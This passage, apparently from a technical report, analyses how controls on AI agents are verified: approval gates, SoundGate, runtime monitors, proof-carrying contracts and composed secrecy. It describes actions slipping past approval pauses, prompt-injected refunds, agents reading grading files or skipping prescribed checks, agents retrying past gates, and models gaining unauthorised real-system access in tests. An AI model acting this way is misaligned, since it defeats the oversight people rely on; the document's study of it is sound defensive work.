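A parallel action can get through only if the agent program starts one. In some programs the developers' workflow starts it, and in others it starts only if the model requests several tool calls at once. To measure how often models do this, Khan gave four models three tasks that had tended to produce parallel calls, with 300 runs per model. Each run passed the model's choice to a LangGraph workflow with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

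Whenever a model requested the calls together, the action got through, because Khan's workflow put the consequential action outside the paused branch. Putting the pause inside the consequential tool would have held the action back. The informative result is the rate of parallel requests, which was 18% overall on tasks chosen because they encourage such requests.

The rate was much lower on more natural tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark that other researchers wrote. In 71 of these turns, the model requested a consequential action, meaning one that would need approval, and it never combined one with a harmless look-up. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns, but Claude never did. Both models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at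 a time.

Relying on that habit would be risky. When Khan set tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan chose those tasks to produce this pattern, but the reference solutions for 60 of 165 τ-bench tasks also need at least two consequential actions. Hostile text can produce the pattern too. When a support ticket contained instructions to issue a refund, models requested the refund alongside look-ups in 121 of 400 runs, and in all 121 the refund took effect during the pause. None of these models was among the leading ones by late 2026, so current rates may be quite different.

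Public bug reports support some of the findings better than others. Khan found 13 reports by other people that describe these kinds of failure, including repeated actions and runs that continued after cancellation. Five concern parallel approvals, but they describe faults in how the framework matched answers to requests. Nobody reported an unapproved parallel action going through, which may be because it is rare or because people don't notice it.

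### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan's repair leaves the frameworks unchanged. SoundGate is a separate program that decides whether each consequential action may take effect. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

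1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. In the timeline, the parallel branch is still ready to send the cancellation at 0.1 seconds, but the wrapper must wait for an answer. Branches that only read data continue. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause. SoundGate also stopped the late and repeated actions in every framework that had shown them. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

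Control B depends heavily on the choice of key, because SoundGate records decisions against the key and doesn't receive the email itself. If the developers use a fixed name such as "supplier order", the approval isn't tied to the text, and a later version of the email could go out under the same approval. A key computed from the recipient and the full text would tie the approval to what the approver read. The drawback is that if the model rewords the email when a step restarts, the new version gets a new key and no longer counts as a duplicate. It would then need a fresh approval, but that seems better than sending a version the approver hasn't read.

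Khan used several methods to check SoundGate's decision rules. A model checker, which explores every order in which events can occur, examined a formal model with four runs and three keys. It covered all 74.8 million reachable states without finding a violation. A separate proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys. As with Amazon's Cedar, these results concern only a model of the program, so Khan ran the same random operations on both and compared their answers and internal records after each step. There was no difference in 12 million operations. When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

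3/n = 3/12,000,000 = 0.00000025,

or one in four million. The limit applies only to operations like the random ones in the test. This work was more than a formality, since randomised tests and model checking each found a fault in earlier versions of SoundGate. One fault allowed SoundGate to release the same action twice.

All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool call must go through the wrapper. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool can still act during a pause or after a rejection or cancellation. The wrapper also passes SoundGate a value that marks whether an action needs approval. If that value wrongly marks an email as not needing approval, SoundGate releases the email at once. Proofs about the five rules don't cover either mistake.

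The operating system can expose the first mistake, a forgotten wrapper. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in an environment where SoundGate was the only reachable network service, and an unwrapped tool's outside connection failed with an error. The mistake then shows up as a broken tool instead of an unapproved email. The actions in these tests didn't need any outside service, but a company that confined its mail tool this way would need a trusted component to deliver approved emails. Files and communication between local programs need separate restrictions, which Khan also demonstrated.

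When SoundGate is unavailable, actions do not proceed by default, so an outage stops the company's outgoing email. SoundGate also does not guarantee that anyone will answer a request, but a company can add a deadline after which a held action counts as rejected.

### What the approver does with the pause

Even an approval control that works perfectly guarantees only that the action waits for an answer. Whether that answer is sound depends on the person, who may not review the action closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64% said that they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review.

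That 64% combines seven questions, so it overstates how general the habit is. For any single type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, the type closest to sending email. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action with a glance can be reasonable.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long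 people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because some may watch the agent work and interrupt it instead, as 57% of all respondents said they did.

The survey relied on developers' own reports, didn't use a random sample, and didn't ask whether they had approved some actions in advance through an allowlist. Usage data point in a similar direction but are also ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that manual review can become a habit, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated reviewer. Because that reviewer is now the default on several of its plans, an organisation that relies on Claude Code's prompts for a control like B should check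 which mode its staff use.

Testing whether approvers make good decisions requires knowing which requests they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. For participants who decided on each action separately, the gate held every action until they answered, but they approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw (40%). Participants weren't risking their own money or data, which may have made them less careful.

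Another group in the same study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They received fewer prompts, 10.9 on average compared with 18, but blocked fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decision. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because a participant approved them at the time.

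The information in an approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and some reports involved both problems. An approver who sees only a script's name cannot practically judge the code inside it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line summaries of code changes were less likely to readily approve four of the riskier types of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

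Control B has an advantage here because an email's recipient and full text fit on one screen and mean the same to the approver as to the supplier. The company could also test its approvers much as Yan did, by occasionally inserting an email with the wrong recipient or a confidential attachment, addressed so that it would do no harm if sent. The share of these emails that approvers reject would be a direct estimate of how much protection they add, which tests of the gate can't provide.

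## What can runtime monitors and logs establish?

The company could also check control B, which requires a person to approve every email, by examining what its agents did in real use. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. A monitor takes a property and the stream of events from one run, and returns a verdict on whether the run has the property.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) contrasts runtime verification with model checking, the method used to explore every state of SoundGate's formal model. Unlike model checking, runtime verification needs only the system's events, not a precise description of the system, so it also works on closed products. However, it covers only the runs that someone observes. It can be done while the system runs or later from a stored log. By itself, it detects violations but does not respond to them.

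### Satisfied, violated or not yet known

A monitor has to judge a run that may not have finished. Bauer and colleagues argue that two verdicts are too few for this, because "no violation so far" could mean either that the property is safe for good or that a violation may still come. They define three. Let u be the trace so far, and let uσ be that trace followed by some endless sequence of further events σ. For a property φ, the verdict on u is:

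- **satisfied** if uσ has the property φ for every σ
- **violated** if uσ has the property φ for no σ
- **not yet known** otherwise.

A monitor that follows this definition reports a violation at the first event that makes one unavoidable, and a definite verdict never changes afterwards.

Their worked example is a rule that a program must not start new threads until it has finished initialising. Control B has the same form because it forbids the system from sending an email until a person has approved it. The monitor for one email needs three states.

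| State | Verdict | If a person approves the email | If the system sends the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Not yet known | Go to Approved | Go to Violated |
| Approved | Satisfied | Stay | Stay |
| Violated | Violated | Stay | Stay |

Every email needs its own copy of the monitor, and the events should identify an email by its recipient and full text, as SoundGate's keys should. Under the table, once an email reaches the Approved state, the system can send it twice without a violation. The sentence "a person approves every email" leaves open whether this is allowed.

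Suppose the operations agent drafts two emails. A person approves email 1, the mail tool sends it, and then a shell command sends email 2 without approval. The monitor's verdicts depend on whether the log records the shell's action.

| Event | Email 1 | Email 2, complete trace | Email 2, last event missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts both emails | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
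| A person approves email 1 | Satisfied | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| The mail tool sends email 1 | Satisfied | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| A shell command sends email 2 | Satisfied | Violated | Not yet known |

In the incomplete trace, email 2 looks exactly like a draft still awaiting a decision. When the run ends, an auditor would reasonably conclude that the system never sent it and that control B held. If the log had instead lost the approval of email 1, the monitor would have reported a violation that never happened. Somebody will probably investigate a false alarm, but missing records of sent emails hide real violations. It is therefore important to have an independent record, such as the kernel events that guardscope compares with a control's own log.

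Logs can also get the order of events wrong. If the approval screen and the mail server keep separate clocks, a merged log may show an email leaving before its approval when it actually left afterward. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines verdicts that stay the same regardless of the order in which a monitor receives two independent events. Those verdicts don't help with control B, which depends on the order of approval and sending. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that cannot observe everything, including one for a property whose violation the monitor could never detect. An accurate report on control B would use a similar verdict for any email sent through the shell.

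Even a perfect log can't establish whether a system meets some requirements, such as a rule that every approval request eventually gets an answer. The log can't prove a violation, because a pending request could still be answered, and it can't prove compliance, because people could ignore the next request. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" when no further events could lead to a definite verdict. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. If the rule requires an answer within an hour, a request that is still unanswered after an hour violates it.

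### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that receives each action before it takes effect can also intervene. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what such a monitor can achieve if it observes one run step by step and can only stop it. Write P(r) for "run r is acceptable". Any policy that this monitor enforces must meet three conditions:

- **It judges runs one at a time.** A system complies exactly when P(r) is true for every run r that it can produce.
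- **Nothing later can excuse a violation.** If P(t) is false for a finite run t, it is false for every continuation of t. The run might end at t, and the monitor has no information about the future.
- **Every violation shows after finitely many steps.** If P(r) is false, it is already false for some finite opening part of r.

Together these conditions describe a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. Control B is a safety property because it doesn't require anyone to approve anything, so an email can wait forever without violating it.

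The words "at most" are necessary because monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds anyone can be kept waiting for a resource. A monitor can detect when the limit passes, but it cannot prevent this because it cannot stop time. Similarly, a monitor can report an answer that misses the one-hour deadline for approvals, but stopping the agent doesn't make the answer arrive on time.

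Schneider expresses enforceable policies as security automata, which resemble the email monitor except that the run stops when the automaton has no permitted move. One example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The company could adapt it for control D, which keeps the inventory file inside the company. The automaton would start in a state that permits sending and switch to one that forbids it when the agent reads the inventory. Schneider warns that this works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor must also receive every relevant step and be safe from interference by the program it monitors, two of the requirements Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor.

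When a model makes a forbidden call, agent harnesses usually return an error and let the model try something else rather than stop the run. Schneider considered monitors that work this way and concluded that they can enforce the same set of policies as monitors that stop the run.

A monitor is more powerful when it can change a program's sequence of actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study edit automata, which can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert actions that it did not attempt. They require a good monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy.

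Suppose the company requires every order email to have a matching entry in its accounts. The agent may send the email first, but the run breaks the rule if it ends without the entry. If a monitor can only stop the run, stopping it when the agent attempts to send the email would block runs that were about to comply, and letting it continue would risk a run that ends without the entry. An edit automaton can hold the email until the agent attempts the entry, then release both.

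Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property, some properties that require something good to happen eventually, and some that belong to neither group. Practical agent controls already hold actions as edit automata do. An approval gate holds an email and releases it later, and Tether holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them. This works only if the agent can continue while the monitor holds an action. If the monitor holds an email until the agent writes the accounts entry, but the agent needs the mail server's receipt number to write that entry, the email will never be sent and the entry will never be written.

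### Why no single log can settle secrecy

A different limit applies to Control D, and better editing would not remove it. For example, two agents might each read the inventory file and then decide whether to email a supplier.

| Stock in the file | Email from an agent with a fixed order | Email from an agent that restocks when low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parts | "Please send 40 parts" | "Please send 40 parts" |
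| 50 parts | "Please send 40 parts" | None |

When the stock is 10, the two agents produce identical traces, but only the restocking agent's email lets the supplier infer something about the file, namely that stock is low. Whether an email leaks anything depends on what the same agent would have sent if the file had been different, which the log does not show.

Secrecy in this sense is a statement about pairs of runs. For all runs r and r′ of the system:

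if r and r′ differ only in the inventory, then outgoing(r) = outgoing(r′).

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so it can accept the first agent and reject the second even though they share a run. Their examples include secure information flow and a service level agreement, which might promise an average response time over many runs.

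An auditor could test secrecy by running the agent with different inventories and comparing the emails it sends the supplier. Language models vary their wording by chance, so a difference between two emails would be weak evidence of a leak. The auditor would need many runs with each inventory to see whether the supplier could use the pattern of messages to tell which inventory the agent had.

Schneider points out that monitors claiming to prevent information flow really enforce a stricter policy that rules out the flow. Label tracking does this. In Tether, the rule for control D blocks every upload once the model has read the inventory. That rule applies to each run separately, so it is a safety property that a monitor can enforce. The same rule on email would stop both agents in the example, including the one whose message was harmless. Some of the false alarms therefore come from the method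 itself, so better engineering can reduce them but not remove them all. The rule ensures secrecy only if the labels follow every route the information can take.

### Rules that respond to an attempt

Several groups have built monitors of these kinds for agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language in which each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check, and a response. For example, one rule consults the user before a bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member. The other possible responses are to stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Schneider analysed monitors that respond by stopping the run, and carrying out a predefined action is a form of insertion.

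In a household simulation, an unprotected agent carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, and in one category it did so 78.57% of the time. With AgentSpec's rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

The test on code used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). Wang and colleagues report a figure above 90%, which seems to leave out two categories where the agent's programs did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%). Most of the remaining misses were programs that leak information indirectly, which formed a single category. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

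People had written these rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks. The results therefore show that the language can express suitable rules, but are weaker evidence about hazards that nobody described in advance. A second experiment, in which OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, is more informative about such hazards. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs among the remaining cases. Some failures came from rules that recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. One of o1's rules for the household agent banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. The paper gives 95.56% both as the precision of the household rules and as the share of risky cases they stopped, but it also gives a recall of 70.96%, so it isn't clear how many hazards they missed.

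AgentSpec works inside the harness and typically adds a few milliseconds to each check. It checks a program's source text, so, like other harness controls, it misses behavior that the text doesn't reveal.

### Predicting a violation

A rule triggered by the forbidden step may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to fetch a parcel are each harmless, but the danger builds up over the sequence.

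ProbGuard estimates the danger from earlier runs. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each possible combination of answers is a state. It then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. If the agent left state i a total of nᵢ times, nᵢⱼ of them for state j, and kᵢ next states are possible, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

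(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

The added 1 gives a possible move a nonzero probability even if nobody has observed it. ProbGuard uses these estimates to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if the result is below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning is an advisory rule, since the model may ignore it.

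The researchers measured both responses on a household agent that used GPT-4o mini.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn if below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop if below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings left about half as many unsafe runs as the most lenient stopping rule, with almost the same number of completed tasks. The strictest stopping rule prevented most unsafe runs, largely by stopping most runs from finishing, and some unsafe runs still occurred.

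ProbGuard was also tested on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. Its longest advance warning of a violation was 38.66 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe drive. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

The estimates came from only 30 recorded runs for each task or driving scenario. For driving, the researchers calculate that ProbGuard would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. For household tasks, where they wanted a stronger guarantee, it would need between 530 and about 100,000. More runs would not make up for a poor choice of facts, because ProbGuard assumes that the future depends only on the current state, and anything relevant that the yes-or-no facts leave out can distort the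 result. The counts also describe only one agent's behavior, so a company that switched to a new model would have to collect them again.

Prediction suits risks that grow gradually. For control B it adds little, because the gate can simply hold the email until someone approves it.

### Obligations and prohibitions

Documented rules include obligations, which an agent must meet, and prohibitions, which it must never break. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) analyzes the two separately. A single event is enough to show that an agent has broken a prohibition, so AgentSpy can raise an alert from one system call. An agent may still meet an obligation later in a run, so a failure is certain only when the run ends. Because there are often several acceptable ways to do a task, AgentSpy reports obligations as scores for a person to interpret.

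AgentSpy runs the agent in a virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts. It does not enforce controls, and it lets harmful actions go ahead inside the machine so that it can record them in full.

To test the prohibitions, the researchers gave an agent five skills and ran each one five times with embedded instructions to run a harmful script and five times without them. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of the 25 runs with the instructions. AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs and in none of the other 32. All four misses involved the same skill, which changed a project setting inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write. The change would have done harm only later, and no rule covered it. AgentSpy's 78% recall combines perfect detection of four kinds of attack with no detection of the fifth, so it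 would be a poor guide to how well AgentSpy detects other kinds.

For the obligation analysis, Bühler and colleagues examined how agents reached correct results in 88 combinations of a task and a model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations, including six in which the agent read the files used for grading. In 15 combinations, at least one run reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied for the task. One agent, which had to find fabricated references in a bibliography, named the right three and passed all nine tests, although none of the look-ups its instructions prescribed had succeeded. A company that documents "the agent checks every reference against a database" could not confirm this from correct answers alone.

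### What a clean record shows

Suppose the company's monitor has recorded 3,000 independent test actions without a violation. If each action had a probability p of causing a violation, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

A run of 3,000 tests with no violations puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the violation rate, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such runs would have no violations. A busy system might take a million actions within weeks, and a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 violations among them. Lowering the bound to one violation in a million actions would take about three million tests with no violations.

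The bound also depends on what the company counts. If the agent tried to send an unapproved email in only 20 of the 3,000 actions, and the gate held all 20, the other 2,980 provide no evidence about the gate. The upper bound on the gate's failure rate is then

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

The record could be clean mostly because the model rarely attempts unapproved emails. If a new model attempted them ten times as often, the same gate could let through ten times as many, and the bound on violations would rise from about 0.1% to about 1% of all actions.

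Treating the actions as independent is another strong assumption. The 3,000 actions might come from 30 runs of 100 actions each. If failures come from something that affects a whole run, such as a settings file that didn't load, the company has only 30 independent observations. It could then claim only that fewer than about 10% of runs are affected.

The monitor also misses some violations, which loosens the bound further. If it detects a random 78% of all violations, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.13%. But misses are seldom random, and a clean record gives no bound on the kinds of violation that the monitor never detects, such as email sent from an unlogged shell command.

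Real use may also contain a different mixture of actions. Let wₖ be the share of actions of kind k, and pₖ the probability that an action of that kind causes a violation. The overall rate is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Testing estimates this sum for the mix of actions in the tests. A kind of action that the tests left out has a share of zero, so its pₖ could be as high as 1 without affecting the result. For example, if AgentSpy's tests had left out the fifth skill, AgentSpy would have detected 14 out of 14 harmful runs, and the results would not have revealed a kind of attack that it missed every time.

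The average matters little against someone who adapts to the monitor, because they can choose the kind of action with the highest pₖ. The company then needs to know whether any kind of action has a high pₖ, and it cannot learn this from a sample of typical actions. Proofs about a policy and searches for unguarded routes address this question more directly, within the limits of their models.

An agent can get past a gate that rarely fails just by retrying. If the gate fails at random once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that keeps trying has a 63% chance of getting through within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The company could stop any run after three refusals, which is a safety property that a simple monitor can enforce. That would reduce the chance to about 0.3% per run, but the overall chance would rise again if someone could keep starting new runs.

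## What do verified controls say about emergent behaviour?

Stopping a run after three refusals limits what an agent can do, but doesn't explain why it kept trying. Documentation often mixes these two subjects. An envelope claim is about the system: no agent can cause effect X through it. A behaviour claim is about an agent: this one won't try to cause X, or will use its permissions well. Let α stand for an agent and runs(α) for all the runs that could occur with α in the system. Then:

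- **Envelope:** for every α, no run in runs(α) contains X.
- **Behaviour:** for this α, few runs in runs(α) contain an attempt at X.

In the example company, control A (only the operations agent can send email) is an envelope claim. "The operations agent chooses suppliers sensibly" is a behaviour claim, and so is any statement about how the two agents will influence each other.

Emergent behaviour arises when models, tools and other agents interact. No single component's specification describes it, so an auditor has no description to test against. An envelope claim avoids this problem by covering every behaviour, foreseen or not, but only for the effects it lists.

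### A guarantee for every possible agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes the most ambitious envelope claim so far. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides sign a contract with three clauses: the agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees; it may send the passport only to the designated consulate; and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

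The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. Each tool call must include a formal proof that the clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever the outside services reply. The Airlock independently computes what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

With a policy language such as Cedar, someone writes rules for which calls to allow, then has to show that every allowed call is safe. In this approach, the parties write down what must stay true, and the agent has to prove that each call keeps it true. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is easy, so the untrusted agent does the difficult work.

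Write C(s) for "state s satisfies the clauses". Each tool has a model D(i, s, s′), which means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. The agent sees only part of the state, its view v, so the proof has to cover every state that the agent can't rule out:

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s), D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

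Without the words "at least one", a call that the model doesn't cover at all would pass automatically. The full condition also allows for changes that happen while the agent prepares its proof.

For the budget, all this reduces to arithmetic. If the agent has already committed €900, a booking that may cost up to q euros needs a proof that

900 + q ≤ 2,000.

The agent can prove the statement for a booking of €1,100 but not for one of €1,101, because it is false for the larger amount. The agent's motives don't affect the result. In one illustrated session, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock rejects the call even though it doesn't detect the attack.

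The general proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each accepted call and each step the Airlock takes between calls preserves them. The clauses therefore hold at every moment, regardless of how the agent chooses its calls. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean.

An agent that never finds a proof does nothing, and doing nothing satisfies every clause, so the guarantee can hold even if the family never gets its trip. The paper reports no experiments on how often agents would find the proofs they need or how well people would write the contracts.

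### What the guarantee assumes

The result rests on seven assumptions. The failures in the last column are illustrations for the travel contract.

| Assumption | What has to be true | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that a call can reach | A retry books two rooms, and the model allows for one |
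| Initialisation and control | The Airlock's own steps start the contract in a compliant state and keep it there | The contract starts with too much money already committed |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Something changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records describe the world correctly | A hotel charges more than the recorded limit |
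| Adequacy | Satisfying the clauses gives the protection that the parties wanted | No clause says which city the hotels must be in |
| Isolation | The agent acts only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent also has the password to the payment account |

Isolation is what justifies the words "for every agent". Let E^α(i, s, s′) mean that a call can reach s′ when agent α is present, and E^•(i, s, s′) that it can do so when none of the agent's processes are running. Isolation implies that, for every α,

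if E^α(i, s, s′), then E^•(i, s, s′).

With isolation, anything that can happen during a call with an agent present could also happen without one. Engineers can therefore check a tool's model once, with no agent running, and rely on it for all agents. Without isolation, they could try to widen the model to include everything an agent might do directly, but if an agent could directly break a clause, no call would ever have a valid proof and the system would refuse all work.

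Ciliberto and colleagues say that none of their assumptions depends on the agent. This is logically correct, since isolation either holds in a given system or doesn't. But the evidence that it holds usually comes partly from tests, and their results can depend on the agent. A weak agent might go months without using a gap that a more capable one would find in an hour.

People sometimes get isolation wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A proof about the tools inside that environment would have given no protection, because it would have relied on the false premise that the environment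 was isolated.

Anthropic later ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, no model had broken the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden external resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these compromised systems outside the sandbox. An auditor who wants to rely on a guarantee like the Airlock's should probably spend more time checking how people set up the boundary than checking the theorem.

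### Harm made of permitted actions

Even if all the technical assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only what the parties wrote. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so every call could satisfy the contract and the trip could still be useless. An agent that looks for the easiest way to satisfy the clauses is especially likely to find such gaps. The researchers suggest using a second agent to show the parties outcomes that a draft contract allows but they might not want. That seems sensible, though nobody has yet measured how many gaps it would find.

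Some goals, such as finding a hotel that suits a family, depend on judgement and can't be written as a formula. For these, the contract can name an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose recorded verdict counts as the truth. The agent then proves that the hotel has a recorded rating of 7 or more. This proof is valid even if the hotel's description was written to get a high rating from the model and the hotel doesn't suit the family.

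Other effects never appear in the modelled state. If the agent's model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, even though the Airlock checks every tool call. A contract can also serve both parties while harming somebody else, and the researchers acknowledge that reliable commitments could make harmful cooperation easier. In the example company, an email may lead a supplier to stop producing a part, but a state that records only who received which message wouldn't include the stoppage.

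Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested this with unmodified MCP servers in an isolated network. Two controllers checked each call against a list of grants, which specify the allowed operations and targets. Both blocked a write to a file outside the grants. But when a workflow read a secret and then included it in an ordinary call to a permitted destination, both delivered the secret, as did a system with no controller.

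A limit on the whole session stopped that leak, but it also blocked an unrelated note after the secret had been read. Liu also passed the secret between tools through a sealed reference, so that the caller never received the text. This blocked the leak and let the note through, but gave no protection if the caller already knew the secret. Every arrangement released a secret whose label was missing or wrong. A perfect record of authorised calls would therefore be weak evidence that control D keeps the inventory file inside the company.

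### Components that are secure only on their own

The company can't conclude that the whole system preserves secrecy by verifying each agent's controls separately. Secrecy concerns pairs of runs, as the example of the two agents that read the inventory showed, so it isn't a safety property, and the standard results about combining safety properties don't apply to it.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Component 1 receives confidential messages from outside and exchanges other confidential messages with component 2. Neither sends confidential messages anywhere else. At an agreed moment, each publicly announces whether the total number of confidential messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Component 1's announcement alone doesn't reveal whether anything arrived from outside, because component 1 could have sent any number of messages itself. Component 2's announcement alone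 doesn't reveal this either, for the same reason.

Once they are connected, every message between them counts towards both totals. If n messages passed between them and k came from outside, the totals are n + k and n, and

(n + k) − n = k.

Anyone who compares the two announcements learns whether k is odd. If the announcements differ, at least one confidential message must have arrived, a fact that neither component would have revealed alone.

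Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. Non-interference requires that confidential activity not affect what outsiders observe. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that it still holds when components are connected without feedback, meaning that nothing a component sends can come back to influence it. They also gave a way to connect components with feedback while preserving non-interference. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property called restrictiveness. If every component has it, the connected system has it too.

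Agents that discuss a task create feedback by design, so the company can't infer from control D holding for each agent that it holds for the pair. Restrictiveness would not be easy to establish either. A language model's output may depend on anything it has read, so any proof would probably have to be about the software around the model.

Proof-carrying contracts have a related difficulty. Engineers can combine a payment module with a booking module, but they must show that running one causes only changes that the other's description already allows. For instance, a hotel might charge for an earlier booking while a new one is under way. The published guarantee covers one agent acting under one contract, so it does not yet apply to agents that influence one another. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the case of several agents with shared resources to a second paper.

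### The same attack record with and without a control

A separate experiment by Liu shows that good behaviour is little evidence about a control. Three models attempted 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in what agents read. Each model worked with no controller, with an access-control list at a gateway, and with a runtime called HCP that keeps grants and records in one place, giving 216 cases. If the first hostile text failed, one of the three models wrote a revised version for a second attempt. Seven cases hit a length limit, which left 209 with a clear result.

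| | No controller | Access-control list | HCP |
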